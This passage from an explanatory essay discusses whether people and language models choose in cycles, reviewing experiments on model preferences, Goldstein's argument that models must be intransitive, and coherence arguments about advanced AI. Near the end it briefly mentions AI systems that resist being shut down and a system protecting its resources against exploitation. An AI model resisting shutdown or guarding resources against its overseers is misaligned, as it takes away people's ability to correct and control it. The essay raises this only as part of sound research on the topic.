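Suppose that Jim's adviser gives the nearest meeting place two points, the second nearest one point, and the farthest none. She chooses A over B on two days, by one point each time, and B over A on the third day, by two points. On average she likes them equally, although she chooses A twice as often. If she decides fastest when the difference is largest, she will choose B more quickly than she chooses A.

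The researchers infer that a person prefers A to B only if, for every time limit, the person chose A within that limit at least as often as B. The adviser chose B more often than A within short time limits, so they do not infer that she prefers A, even though she chose it more often overall.

They applied the rule to two earlier experiments with lotteries similar to Tversky's, and looked at every loop of three or more lotteries. The figures are averages across participants:

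| | 60 participants | 30 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Loops in which the rule revealed every preference | 21% | 54% |
| Share of those loops in which the preferences were cyclic | 19% | 14% |
| Share of all majority cycles that the rule confirmed | 19% | 40% |

The second row gives the study's headline figures, 19% and 14%, which are not the percentages of people's observed cycles that were real. The third row gives the share of observed majority cycles that the rule confirmed. The unconfirmed cycles could be either noise or cyclic preferences.

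Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model combining transitive preferences with noise can explain the confirmed cycles. This is true under their assumptions if we know the exact choice probabilities and response times. But participants in the larger experiment made each choice only 12 times under each of four conditions, and those in the smaller one made each choice 20 times. With so few repetitions, someone who is indifferent could meet the criterion by chance.

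In the larger experiment, the ten loops with the highest rates of confirmed cycles all involved lotteries whose neighbouring prizes were only $1.27 apart. People are probably nearly indifferent between such lotteries. In the loop with the highest rate, people took two small steps towards a better chance of winning and then one large step back towards a bigger prize, the reverse of what Tversky predicted. The researchers suggest that people accept small trade-offs but reject the large one they add up to. That may be right, but a cycle that recurs in a second round of choices is more convincing evidence of a cyclic preference, because the same cycle is less likely to occur twice by chance.

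Neither repetition nor response times can rule out a stable way of settling ties. Someone with a preferential gap between every pair of Tversky's gambles might always choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles and the better chance of winning between distant ones. They would repeat the same cycle, perhaps quickly, without preferring any gamble to another. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore recommend letting people say they are indifferent instead of forcing them to choose. Butler and Pogrebna's students could mark a preference as slight or strong, but had to state one before they could continue.

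## How often do language models choose in cycles?

When psychologists ask a person the same question repeatedly, boredom or memory can affect the answers. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are easier to test because researchers can ask each question in a new conversation, with no record of the earlier ones. The answers can still vary, because the model gives a probability to every possible next "token" (a word or part of a word) and the software draws one using those probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software takes the most probable token, so the same question nearly always gets the same answer.

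Published results seem to range from almost no cycles to inconsistent choices in 40% of cases. Most of the difference comes from what the researchers asked the models to compare and what they counted as inconsistent.

### Cycles among 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models, ranging from very small ones to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer and told it to answer only "A" or "B". For each pair, they asked the question ten times in each order at temperature 1 and combined the answers into a choice probability.

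Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. After a random first batch, their program favoured pairs that seemed close in value and outcomes that it had rarely compared. They then fitted a statistical model in which each outcome's utility varies around an average μ with a spread σ:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ turns the result into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to one half. The outcome with the higher average wins more than half the time, so the fitted model can never contain a majority cycle. But it can violate strong stochastic transitivity, because a large spread in one outcome moves the probabilities in all its comparisons closer to one half. The fit was better for language models that scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

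The researchers also drew groups of three outcomes at random and estimated the probability of a cycle, which would be 25% if each choice were a coin toss. The probability fell steeply as the models became more capable, to below 1% for the largest.

A cycle rate below 1% is more impressive if they counted single answers than if they took the majority of many. For their method, they cite an appendix, but it covers only the robustness of the fitted utilities. Suppose a model has a transitive ranking but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time on every pair. With one answer per pair, 16% of groups of three options will be cycles. With the majority of 20 independent answers, almost none will be, because the majority will be wrong on fewer than one in a thousand pairs. Their graph is labeled as showing cycles in "sampled preferences", which suggests single answers. If so, and if the model errs at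 the same rate e on every pair, the probability of a cycle is e(1 − e), so a cycle rate below 1% means an error rate of about 1% or less.

But the error rate may differ between pairs, and many comparisons are easy because the outcomes differ so much in value. Suppose a model can only sort the 500 outcomes into five equal grades, from terrible to excellent, and chooses at random between outcomes in the same grade. It can produce a cycle only when all three outcomes share a grade, which happens in about 3.9% of groups of three. A quarter of those will be cycles, so the overall rate will be 0.98%. A rate below 1% is therefore good evidence that a model has reliable preferences between outcomes of very different value, but weak evidence that it consistently ranks outcomes of similar value.

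### The order of the options

Models often favour an option because of where it appears. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever outcome came first. It chose the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount was $1,000. The researchers conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always answering "A" when it has to pick. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B" in such cases.

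The researchers support this by showing that the fitted utilities predict new choices much better if they first average the answers from the two orders, so that always answering "A" counts as a tie. This is good evidence that position and content both affect the answers, but weaker evidence of indifference, since averaging would also improve the fit if position biased the answers to close questions. The car example also doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. If GPT-4o were exactly indifferent at $3,000, one more dollar should settle the choice, but the researchers changed the sum by thousands.

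A model that always picks the first option can produce either a ranking or a cycle, depending on the order of the options. If the questions list A before B, B before C and A before C, its choices fit the ranking A, B, C. If the last question lists C before A instead, its choices form a cycle. Asking each question in both orders and averaging the results removes both patterns, because every pair becomes a tie.

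Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, analysed the two orders separately. They showed five models pairs of one-sentence descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was morally worse. Each wrongdoing violated one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being. There were six sets of seven descriptions, each set containing wrongs of roughly similar severity, and the models were asked about all 21 pairs in each set.

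They used a method from an earlier study by Song and colleagues, reading the probability that each model gave to "1" and to "2" as its first token instead of sampling answers. This gives the choice probability without sampling error, but it excludes Anthropic's Claude models, for which these probabilities are not available. It also means the models could not reason before answering.

With five models, six sets and two orders, there were 60 sets of choices:

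| Condition | Sets that met it |
|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | 36 (60%) |
| One ranking, followed with at least 90% probability on every pair | 8 (13%) |
| Some mixture of transitive rankings | 13 (22%) |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best. It met the weak condition in 10 of its 12 sets and accounted for six of the eight sets that met the 90% condition.

Coin tosses would produce a transitive pattern among seven options only 0.24% of the time, so 60% is far above chance. A 40% failure rate can also be consistent with a cycle rate near 1%, because seven options form 35 groups of three and a single cycle makes the whole set fail. If 1% of groups were cycles, and they occurred independently, about 30% of sets would contain at least one. The test also counts near-ties, so three probabilities of 51% around a loop are a failure. The 22% figure can also include cases without a majority cycle.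 A model that is certain about two pairs and only 70% sure about the third fits no mixture of rankings, for the same reason as Bob's adviser, but it has no majority cycle.

A more troubling result is that reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking or the violations that Wasson and colleagues found for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and set. In one set, xAI's Grok model ranked harm to people's physical well-being worst in one order and second least bad in the other, and most of the other principles changed places too. We would expect a nearly full reversal if position decided most pairs. This fits the idea that models choose by position when options are close, but it also means that a ranking from one order may have little to do with the options.

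The researchers then averaged all 12 probabilities for each pair of principles. With these averages, four of the five models met the weak and mixture conditions, and all four ranked violations of physical care worst and violations of loyalty least bad. Yet for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the ranking from the averages did not match any of the 12 separate sets. The averaged probabilities for Google's Gemini fitted a mixture of rankings, but those in each separate set did not.

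If a model chooses in a cycle in one set and in the reverse cycle in another, the average is a tie on every pair, which is consistent with a mixture of transitive rankings. Combining intransitive choices can therefore remove a cycle, just as combining transitive rankings created one for Jim's adviser. But the averages for Meta's Llama 4 still violated the weak condition in 11 of the 35 groups of three, slightly more than the 8.75 expected from coin tosses.

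Wasson and colleagues may go too far in calling the averaged rankings an artefact. Human raters judged the violations of physical care more severe than those of loyalty in every set, so the averages may reflect a real tendency to call the more severe act worse. However, the averages cannot show that a model applies this ranking consistently from one question to the next. Mazeika and colleagues' averages are less likely to hide such inconsistency, because they combine two versions of the same question rather than different questions, but they still hide any effect of an option's position.

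### Seven steps on a ladder

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) designed a test of close comparisons in *Incoherent Values?*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each of a set of outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list into a "ladder" of seven versions that differed in one property, ordered from least to most desirable. Their instructions gave the example of a generator ranging from poor to excellent. They kept the 100 of 146 ladders that another model, GPT-5.5, could put in the intended order and that passed two other checks.

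The researchers compared every step of each ladder with the same 30 statements about other things. They ran each comparison 20 times, ten in each order. If a model prefers a better generator to a worse one, improving the generator should never make the model less likely to choose it over, say, a horse. So for each ladder and statement, they plotted how often each of the seven steps won, and checked whether the win rate ever fell as the steps improved. This gave 3,000 curves per model.

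The researchers tested 16 configurations, counting a model with and without reasoning as two. When the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time on average. But only 59.5% of the curves never fell, ranging from 10.1% to 80.1%.

GLM-4.5 Base, which had not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, scored lowest. Ajayi and colleagues attribute its score to curves with a strong trend in the wrong direction. Because they have no direct-comparison figure for this model, leaving it out makes the comparison with the 97.3% fairer. The average is then 62.8% and the lowest score is 25.3%.

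The models responded to the differences between steps, and their choices mostly moved in the right direction, with some reversals. In 77.2% of the curves, the win rate had a statistically significant upward trend. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to 80% of the comparisons for each ladder and used it to predict the rest. In 95% of cases, it predicted them significantly better than it did after the researchers shuffled the step labels.

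A curve fails if it falls at any one of six places. If falls were independent and equally likely at each place, a 40% failure rate would mean a fall at about 8% of the places.

### When is a dip a cycle?

Suppose a model always prefers the better of two generators when it compares them directly. The table gives three ways a generator's win rate against a horse might fall when the generator improves.

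| Worse generator against horse | Better generator against horse | What the choices imply |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | It prefers both generators to the horse |
| 100% | 50% | It prefers the worse generator to the horse, but the better one only ties |
| 60% | 40% | Better generator over worse, worse generator over horse, horse over better generator |

Every row violates strong stochastic transitivity, but only the last is a majority cycle, because only its curve falls below one half. The middle row resembles the milder version of Mr. S.'s preferences, in which he is indifferent between two of the jobs.

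A dip is harder to excuse than the child's choices between the bicycle and the pony. Adding a bell may not settle the child's choice, but it shouldn't make the bicycle lose more often. If the model always ranks the better generator above the worse one, any transitive ranking that puts the worse one above the horse also puts the better one above the horse. A mixture of such rankings therefore can't produce a dip. If the model picks the better generator over the worse one only 97% of the time, a mixture can explain a dip of up to three percentage points.

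A model can have very few cycles among 500 outcomes and still produce many curves that dip, because a dip need not be a cycle. The ladders also concentrate on small differences, which a random group of three outcomes would rarely include.

We can't tell from Ajayi and colleagues' figures how many of the dips were cycles. They define a measure that comes close to counting cycles, the share of curves that switch between reliably winning and reliably losing more than once, but they give no results for it. They report that the models' win rates were usually near 0% or 100%. A fall from near 100% to near 0% would be a majority cycle, but a fall from 100% to 95% also counts as a dip.

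Chance alone can make a measured curve dip. Suppose a model's true win rate is 50% at one step and 60% at the next, and we estimate each from 20 independent answers. The second estimate will be lower than the first about 21% of the time. If the true rates rose from 20% to 80% in steps of ten points, more than two-thirds of the measured curves would dip somewhere. By this calculation, noise could account for all the observed failures and more.

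But the trials were not independent. Ajayi and colleagues ran them at temperature 0, so ten repetitions of a question with the options in the same order would mostly give the same answer, at least when the model did not reason first. The 20 trials then amount to little more than one trial in each order. If the repeated answers are identical, the win rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a fall from 100% to 50% means that the better generator beat the horse in only one order. Random variation therefore probably explains fewer dips than the calculation suggests, and the order of the options may explain many. The researchers also describe a test for whether the dips could be sampling noise, again without giving its results, and they would need to account for the repeated answers there too.

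### Reasoning and size

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with this feature on and off:

| Model | Curves that never fell: off | On | Curves with a significant upward trend: off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
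| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

In five of the six models, reasoning raised the share of curves that never fell, with large increases in the three versions of GPT-5.4. In GLM-4.5 Hybrid, reasoning lowered the share by almost nine percentage points.

But in every model, reasoning also reduced the share of curves with a significant upward trend. A curve that stays at 0% or 100% for all seven steps never falls, so it passes the test even though the model's choices didn't respond to the changes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the best score in the study, but at least 22% of its curves passed without a significant trend (80.1% never fell, and 42.0% had no such trend). Always preferring any generator to a horse is coherent, but a model can score well by taking a firm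 side in each comparison, without ordering the close cases correctly. This is probably not the only effect of reasoning, since the choices of the three GPT-5.4 models also became somewhat easier to predict.

Size made no consistent difference within the GPT-5.4 family. Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full model, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, might make the small model's choices more coherent. Three models from one company are too few to test that idea.

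This does not refute the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found. Their models differed much more in ability, and the smallest had only half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Greater ability could help a model separate outcomes of very different value without helping it order seven similar ones. The two groups also measured different things, so one measure can stay flat while the other changes steeply.

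Subject matter had a large effect too. With reasoning on, 89% of the curves about life and species never fell, compared with 39% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in the text they learned from, since people argue more about freedom and religion. But the comparison used only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion, so a few badly worded steps could have produced much of the difference.

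Wasson and colleagues finished their queries in April 2026, and Ajayi and colleagues used versions of GPT-5.4 from March 2026. Neither set of results covers models released since then.

### Several rankings, or none

A model might also choose in cycles because it draws on several rankings, as Jim's adviser did. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes this and uses a statistical model to recover the separate rankings from the combined choices. In its example, one ranking is A, B, C and the other is B, C, A. If a model uses each half the time, it will always choose B over C, but it will choose A over B, and C over A, only half the time. If it answers each of the three questions once, its answers will form a cycle 25% of the time.

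Two rankings cannot produce a stable majority cycle, however, because that takes at least three. If a model uses one of the two more often, the option which that ranking places higher in each pair will win most of the choices in the long run. If the model uses both equally, the pairs on which they disagree will be ties. The proposal therefore explains cycles in a small sample of answers more easily than cycles that persist over many repetitions.

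This result need not conflict with Wasson and colleagues' finding that only 22% of their sets fitted any mixture of rankings, because two rankings can predict a model's choices better than one even if no mixture fits them exactly.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) studied prices instead of choices. The models estimated how much a person would pay for something, based on that person's own description of what they like. If a model estimates that someone would pay $50 for a lamp and $30 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $20 to exchange the clock for the lamp. The researchers developed statistical tests for departures from this kind of consistency, and concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates.

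Such an inconsistency need not be a cycle. If the model estimates that the person would pay $35 to exchange the clock for the lamp, its estimates differ by $15, but all of them imply that the person prefers the lamp. Estimates for three items form a cycle only if they imply that the person would pay for every exchange around the loop. The estimates also concern someone else's preferences, so they do not show what the model itself would choose. They can still affect what the person gets. If the lamp costs $25 more than the clock, a shopping assistant that relied on the separate prices would buy the clock, while one that relied on the exchange estimate would buy the lamp.

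## What does a cycle in a language model's choices say about the model?

Suppose a charity asks a language model which project to fund. In three separate conversations, the model picks a well over a clinic, the clinic over a school, and the school over the well. If a person made these choices and stood by them, we would have some reason to call their preferences incoherent. But a model can produce the same cycle in several ways, most of which don't involve cyclic preferences.

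| Possible source of the cycle | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Random variation | When the charity repeats the questions, the cycle comes and goes, and sometimes runs in reverse |
| The wording or order of the options | The cycle breaks or changes direction when the charity swaps the options or rephrases them |
| A preferential gap that the forced choice hides | The model answers "neither" when it can, and still does so after a small improvement to either project |
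| Several personas, each with a transitive ranking | The choices fit a ranking when the model keeps to one role |
| A rule that settles conflicting considerations pair by pair | The cycle appears or disappears as the differences between the projects grow or shrink |
| A settled cyclic preference | The model sees all three choices together, stands by them, and gives something up to act on them |

At temperature 0 a model nearly always repeats its answer, so a cycle that recurs twenty times may still depend on how the question happened to be worded. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) recommends describing the same formal problem in several ways. He counts any inconsistency between the answers as a violation, which makes sense if the aim is reliable behaviour. But if the choice between the well and the clinic changes with the phrasing, the model probably has no settled preference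 between them.

A model may also answer "neither" because training taught it to avoid taking sides. If it still gives that answer when one project would help a thousand times as many people as the other, the answer is weak evidence of gaps. A fixed role does not always make choices more consistent, either. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found models' choices became less consistent when they took on specialist roles such as economist or biotechnology expert.

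A pairwise rule can also lead to a settled preference. The model might ignore small differences in cost but not large ones, as Fred did with his lunches. If it drops one of its pairwise choices when it is offered all three projects, the rule was only a shortcut. If it keeps them all, it has policies that it cannot carry out together when all three are available. Only this settled cycle is clearly practical incoherence, though Baumann, who defends Fred, might disagree.

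Researchers should also allow for noise before calling a model irrational. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model for the probability that a patient has a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. They assume that a rational agent may still choose somewhat randomly. But if the model acts on the probability it reports, then for anyone who knows that probability, also knowing whether the patient has the disease should not help predict the diagnosis. If it does help, the reported probability cannot be the belief behind the choice. This test concerns beliefs, but tests for cyclic preferences in people also allow for some randomness in choices.

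### Goldstein's argument that models must have cycles

Goldstein argues in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* that language models are bound to choose in cycles because they estimate which answer is most likely to follow the question, rather than choosing the option with the highest expected value. No amount of extra computing power or data changes this.

His example has three options, which we can take to be the well (A), the clinic (B) and the school (C). The model spreads its probability over four possible rankings:

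| Ranking | Weight | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | 0.2 | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | A | C | C |
| C, B, A | 0.2 | B | C | C |

Adding up the weights gives a probability of 0.6 each to choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. At temperature 0 the model always gives the more probable answer, so its choices form a cycle. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with rankings in place of voters.

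If the software draws answers at random instead, the three choices will form a cycle 28% of the time (0.6³ + 0.4³), barely more often than coin tosses would. Goldstein considers this even worse for the model, because two rankings are then enough to produce a cycle. A model that gives the ranking A, B, C a weight of 0.9 and the ranking C, B, A a weight of 0.1 will cycle 9% of the time, as often as a person with a transitive ranking who gets one answer in ten wrong. Occasional cycles like these are ordinary noise, so the case at temperature 0 is more interesting.

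Goldstein gives a parallel argument about beliefs. Suppose two events cannot both happen, and a model considers three hypotheses about their chances:

- 30% and 40%, with a weight of 0.4
- 10% and 20%, with a weight of 0.3
- 20% and 10%, with a weight of 0.3

If someone asks about each event separately, the model's most likely answers are 30% and 40%. If they ask for the chance that one or the other happens, its most likely answer is 30%, because the last two hypotheses agree on that figure. Someone could exploit these answers with a Dutch book. A person with the same doubts would average the hypotheses and say 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

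Each of the three projects ranks second on average, so an agent that averaged their rankings would be indifferent between them. The cycle in Goldstein's example therefore arises among options that are tied overall. In each pair, the model turns a slight lead into a firm choice, and the three choices form a cycle.

### Do his assumptions hold?

Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model is "semantically coherent", meaning that its probabilities for answers depend on what the questions mean. The probability that it answers "yes" to "Is A true?" should equal the probability that it answers "no" to "Is A not true?". Similarly, a single set of weights on rankings should determine its answers about all three projects.

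Actual models often fall short of this. Goldstein mentions the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" cannot say who the first woman in space was. Reordering the options can also change a model's choice, although it doesn't change what they mean. If all of a model's choices came from one set of weights, some mixture of transitive rankings would fit them, but Wasson and colleagues found no such mixture for most of their sets. Goldstein's mechanism therefore cannot fully explain most of the choices they measured. It may still describe what would remain in a model without these faults.

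A model could avoid the cycle by being semantically incoherent in a more useful way. It could still choose A over B and B over C, and then pick A over C because those choices imply it. Goldstein replies that this would make the model worse at predicting text. If 60% of the relevant texts rank C above A, a model that always predicts A will often be wrong. This is a good reply for a model trained only to predict text. But developers usually train chatbots further to give answers that people like, and this can reward consistency even when it makes prediction somewhat worse. Goldstein mentions this training but considers it irrelevant to his argument.

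The other assumption is that the model remains uncertain which ranking to follow. He argues that training discourages extreme probabilities, and that a cycle is guaranteed once the model spreads its probability over enough rankings. The second claim is too strong. If one ranking has more than half the probability, a model at temperature 0 will follow it on every pair. Even when no ranking has that much, the rankings may not differ in a way that produces a cycle.

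Suppose the charity is choosing between a small, a medium and a large clinic, and no ranking puts the medium one last. Any ranking that puts the small clinic above the medium one must put the large one last. So if small beats medium, small also beats large, and there is no cycle. The same reasoning rules out a cycle in the other direction. But in Goldstein's example, each project comes last in at least one ranking. He acknowledges that much depends on whether a model's uncertainty is confined to rankings that largely agree.

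Reasoning before an answer complicates the argument, because the model predicts its answer partly from that reasoning. After a page arguing for the well, the model may be almost certain to answer "the well". But if the software draws the reasoning at random, the model may argue just as persuasively for the clinic in the next conversation. It would then resemble Jim's adviser, who follows one transitive ranking at a time but not always the same one.

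### The model or the conversation?

Goldstein's argument applies to questions asked in separate conversations. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so it can take them into account. He therefore distinguishes two possible agents, the underlying model and an agent that exists only within one conversation.

Suppose the model treats each answer as evidence about which ranking it is following. After it picks A over B, only the rankings A > B > C and C > A > B are left, and the first is twice as likely as the second. It then picks B over C, which leaves only A > B > C, so it picks A over C and there is no cycle. But if the conversation starts with C against A, the model picks C, which rules out A > B > C, and then picks B over A. A comes first in one conversation and last in the other, even though both sets of choices are transitive.

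If preferences belong to the agent in a conversation, three separate prompts elicit one preference from each of three agents. None of these agents has chosen in a cycle, just as none of Condorcet's voters has cyclic preferences. If preferences instead belong to the underlying model, the prompts reveal its lasting dispositions, which do form a cycle.

Attributing preferences to the conversation only partly solves the problem. Before the first question, the agent in every conversation is already disposed to pick A over B if asked about that pair first, and likewise B over C and C over A. If a preference is a disposition to choose, the agent starts with cyclic preferences and loses the cycle by answering. Goldstein compares this to resolute choice, in which a person sticks to earlier decisions. He leaves open whether the agent's preferences have become coherent or its earlier answers merely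 override them.

We could test this by letting the model choose A over B and B over C, then asking it in the same conversation to choose between A and C for an unrelated charity. If it picks A, it seems to have adopted a ranking. If it goes back to C, it was probably only keeping its answers for the first charity consistent.

Researchers' methods imply different views about whether preferences belong to the model or to the roles it plays. Yamin and colleagues treat the model as the agent, asking for its beliefs and actions in separate conversations so that one answer cannot influence the other. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions and testing for consistency only within that role, because a weather forecaster and an investor need not agree. A cycle that appears only when choices from both roles are combined would then not show that either role is inconsistent.

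The risk to the charity depends on how it uses the model. If it starts a new conversation for every offer, it could pay to swap the clinic for the well, the well for the school, and the school for the clinic, regardless of who or what has the preferences. Goldstein suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources from AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs, and that short conversations would make this easier. But this would work only on a system that handled each offer without information about the others, and a system with resources to protect would have good reason to keep records.

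### Can a model be too inconsistent to have preferences?

Some philosophers hold that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to explain its behaviour. Goldstein associates this approach with Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett. The strictest version requires the behaviour to satisfy all the axioms of decision theory, so nothing with cyclic choices would have beliefs or desires. Goldstein thinks this is too strict, since people may also have intransitive preferences. He also imagines an organism that makes the best choice 95% of the time and chooses at random otherwise. We would still explain its behaviour by what it wants.

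He argues that language models are different because a model always produces its answers from its token probabilities, so its failures are neither random lapses nor the effects of particular biases. He says these probabilities explain its behaviour better than desires would.

This contrast is not convincing as it stands. A complete account of Mr. S.'s brain would explain his choices in more detail than his interest in prestige and money does, but it would not show that he lacks this interest. A model's token probabilities also need an explanation, and preferences might be part of a good one. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to some of the models' choices, and these utilities helped to predict other choices. This is some evidence of a stable pattern, at least among outcomes of very different value.

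But the objection does limit what a cycle can show. If coin flips decided between each pair of the charity's projects, they would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, and nobody would call the coin irrational. If a model's choices were equally disorderly, it would have no preferences to criticise. We can call a model's preferences incoherent only if its other choices are orderly enough to show that it has preferences.

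### Do the cycles reflect disagreement in the training texts?

In the ladder experiment, models most often turned against an improved option when the subject was religion or personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that these reversals could be "model fidelity" to disagreements in the training texts. If so, the inconsistency would reflect a conflict of values rather than an error.

They argue that simple noise would have affected every subject equally. They also found that reasoning helped least where the models were least consistent. With reasoning, the share of GPT-5.4's curves that never fell rose from 56% to 90% for life and species, but only from 7% to 10% for religion.

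Neither argument is decisive. Noise affects close choices most, so it will cause more reversals in any subject where the comparisons happen to be close. The religion figures also come from a single ladder. Win rates near 0% or 100% don't show firm preferences either, because at temperature 0 Goldstein's model would pick A over B every time despite giving A a probability of only 0.6.

Disagreement about how much religion matters could not cause these reversals by itself either. Writers may disagree about whether a thriving religious community is better than a new hospital. But if they all prefer a thriving community to a struggling one, no mixture of their rankings can produce a reversal, as with the generators and the horse. Some writers do think religion is better in decline, but the models rarely chose the worse version of an option over the better one.

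A more plausible explanation is that different wordings evoke different considerations. One description of the community might suggest charity and friendship, while the next might suggest pressure to conform. Ajayi and colleagues also consider this possibility. The conflicting considerations would come from the training texts, and the model's choices would reverse because the wording changed which considerations influenced them. To test this, researchers could ask a model to answer first as a devout believer and then as a committed secularist. If its choices were consistent in each role, a mixture of personas would be a good explanation, but if they were inconsistent in both, the wording would be a more likely cause.

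Even if disagreement is the source, "fidelity" is a generous description. A model can represent a disagreement accurately by explaining each side. The charity would learn neither side's view from a model that favoured or opposed religious projects depending on how someone phrased the question.

### Will more capable systems stop choosing in cycles?

For many years, people concerned about AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems will have coherent preferences because incoherent ones are costly. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out the argument roughly as follows:

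1. There are theorems showing that unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another in some respect it cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose such strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent them as maximising expected utility.

Expected utility is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent that maximises it must have transitive preferences.

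Thornley replies that no theorem supports the first premise. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms, including completeness and transitivity. Money-pump arguments, unlike their theorem, are about losses, but they also depend on assumptions about how agents make a series of choices.

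He mainly challenges completeness. Suppose an AI system has a preferential gap between a school and a clinic, and prefers the school to a slightly worse school. It might swap the school for the clinic and then the clinic for the worse school. To avoid ending up with the worse school, it can refuse any option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. This rule doesn't make it act against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer the worse school to the clinic.

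The rule is much less helpful to a system with a cycle. Suppose it prefers the well to the clinic, the clinic to the school, and the school to the well. It has swapped the clinic for the well, and someone now offers it the school. Under the rule, it should refuse, because it has already turned down the clinic, which it prefers to the school. But refusing goes against its preference for the school over the well. Pressure to avoid losses therefore gives a system more reason to give up cycles than to give up gaps. This matters to Thornley, who hopes to use gaps to design AI systems that do not resist being shut down.

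Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, also rejects the general argument, but for a different reason. He accepts that there are money-pump arguments for transitivity and suspects the one for completeness works too, at least for predicting behaviour. He thinks the general argument fails for continuity, an axiom which implies that an agent will accept a small enough risk of something bad for the sake of something better. A system that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk, a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk, and so on without end, which may be unwise but isn't a guaranteed loss.

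Bales's objection therefore does not defeat a narrower argument for transitivity. Developers will probably work hard to make advanced systems competent, and a system that anyone can exploit is less competent. This argument is plausible for cycles that often cause losses, but much less persuasive for cycles that nobody exploits, or for a system that avoids losses by keeping records of its trades. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) similarly concludes that there will be some pressure towards coherence but no guarantee of it.

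The researcher Katja Grace asks why an incoherent agent would see any reason to change. Mr. S. loses $75 to the money pump, but he considers each swap an improvement, so it is unclear why he should reform his preferences because of the loss and ignore the improvements. Grace also imagines someone who would trade an apple for $1 or for $2 and be indifferent in both cases. By making such trades, they could move between any two combinations of apples and money without ever seeming to lose. They could then justify becoming less coherent as easily as becoming more coherent. Grace notes that people do seem to become more coherent over time, and would like an explanation.

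Her question is a good one about an agent that has to reform itself, but a developer can train an AI model to be more consistent whether or not the model has any reason to change. A charity that loses money through its model's cycles, for example, can complain to the developer.

Andrews proposes a way of doing this without human judgements about which choices are good. One of his tests gives a model a budget and a list of prices. If the model buys one basket when it could have afforded another, this counts as choosing the first over the second. Suppose medical kits cost £1 and books £2, and the model buys two kits and four books for £10. It could have bought four kits and two books for £8. Then the prices swap, and the model buys four kits and two books for £10, although its earlier basket would now cost £8. If more of either item is always better, these choices contradict each other.

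The penalty is the fraction by which we would have to shrink the budgets to remove the contradiction, which here is 20%, or 0.2. The same test can detect cycles among many baskets. If it finds no violation, a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat guarantees that some utility function fits all the purchases. Andrews cites Chen and colleagues (2023), who found average penalties below 0.003 for GPT-3.5, though with only two goods and relatively few budgets.

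Andrews also cites studies in which further training made models' probability judgements more consistent. This is evidence that training can reduce such failures, although it doesn't refute Goldstein's claim that some will always remain. Passing the budget test would show only that a model's purchases fit a single utility function, not that the model had gained preferences of its own.

Andrews emphasises that the function could also be terrible. The model would pass the test perfectly if it spent the charity's entire budget on books every time, whatever the prices and however badly people needed medicine.

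## What does a reward model learn from comparisons that form a cycle?

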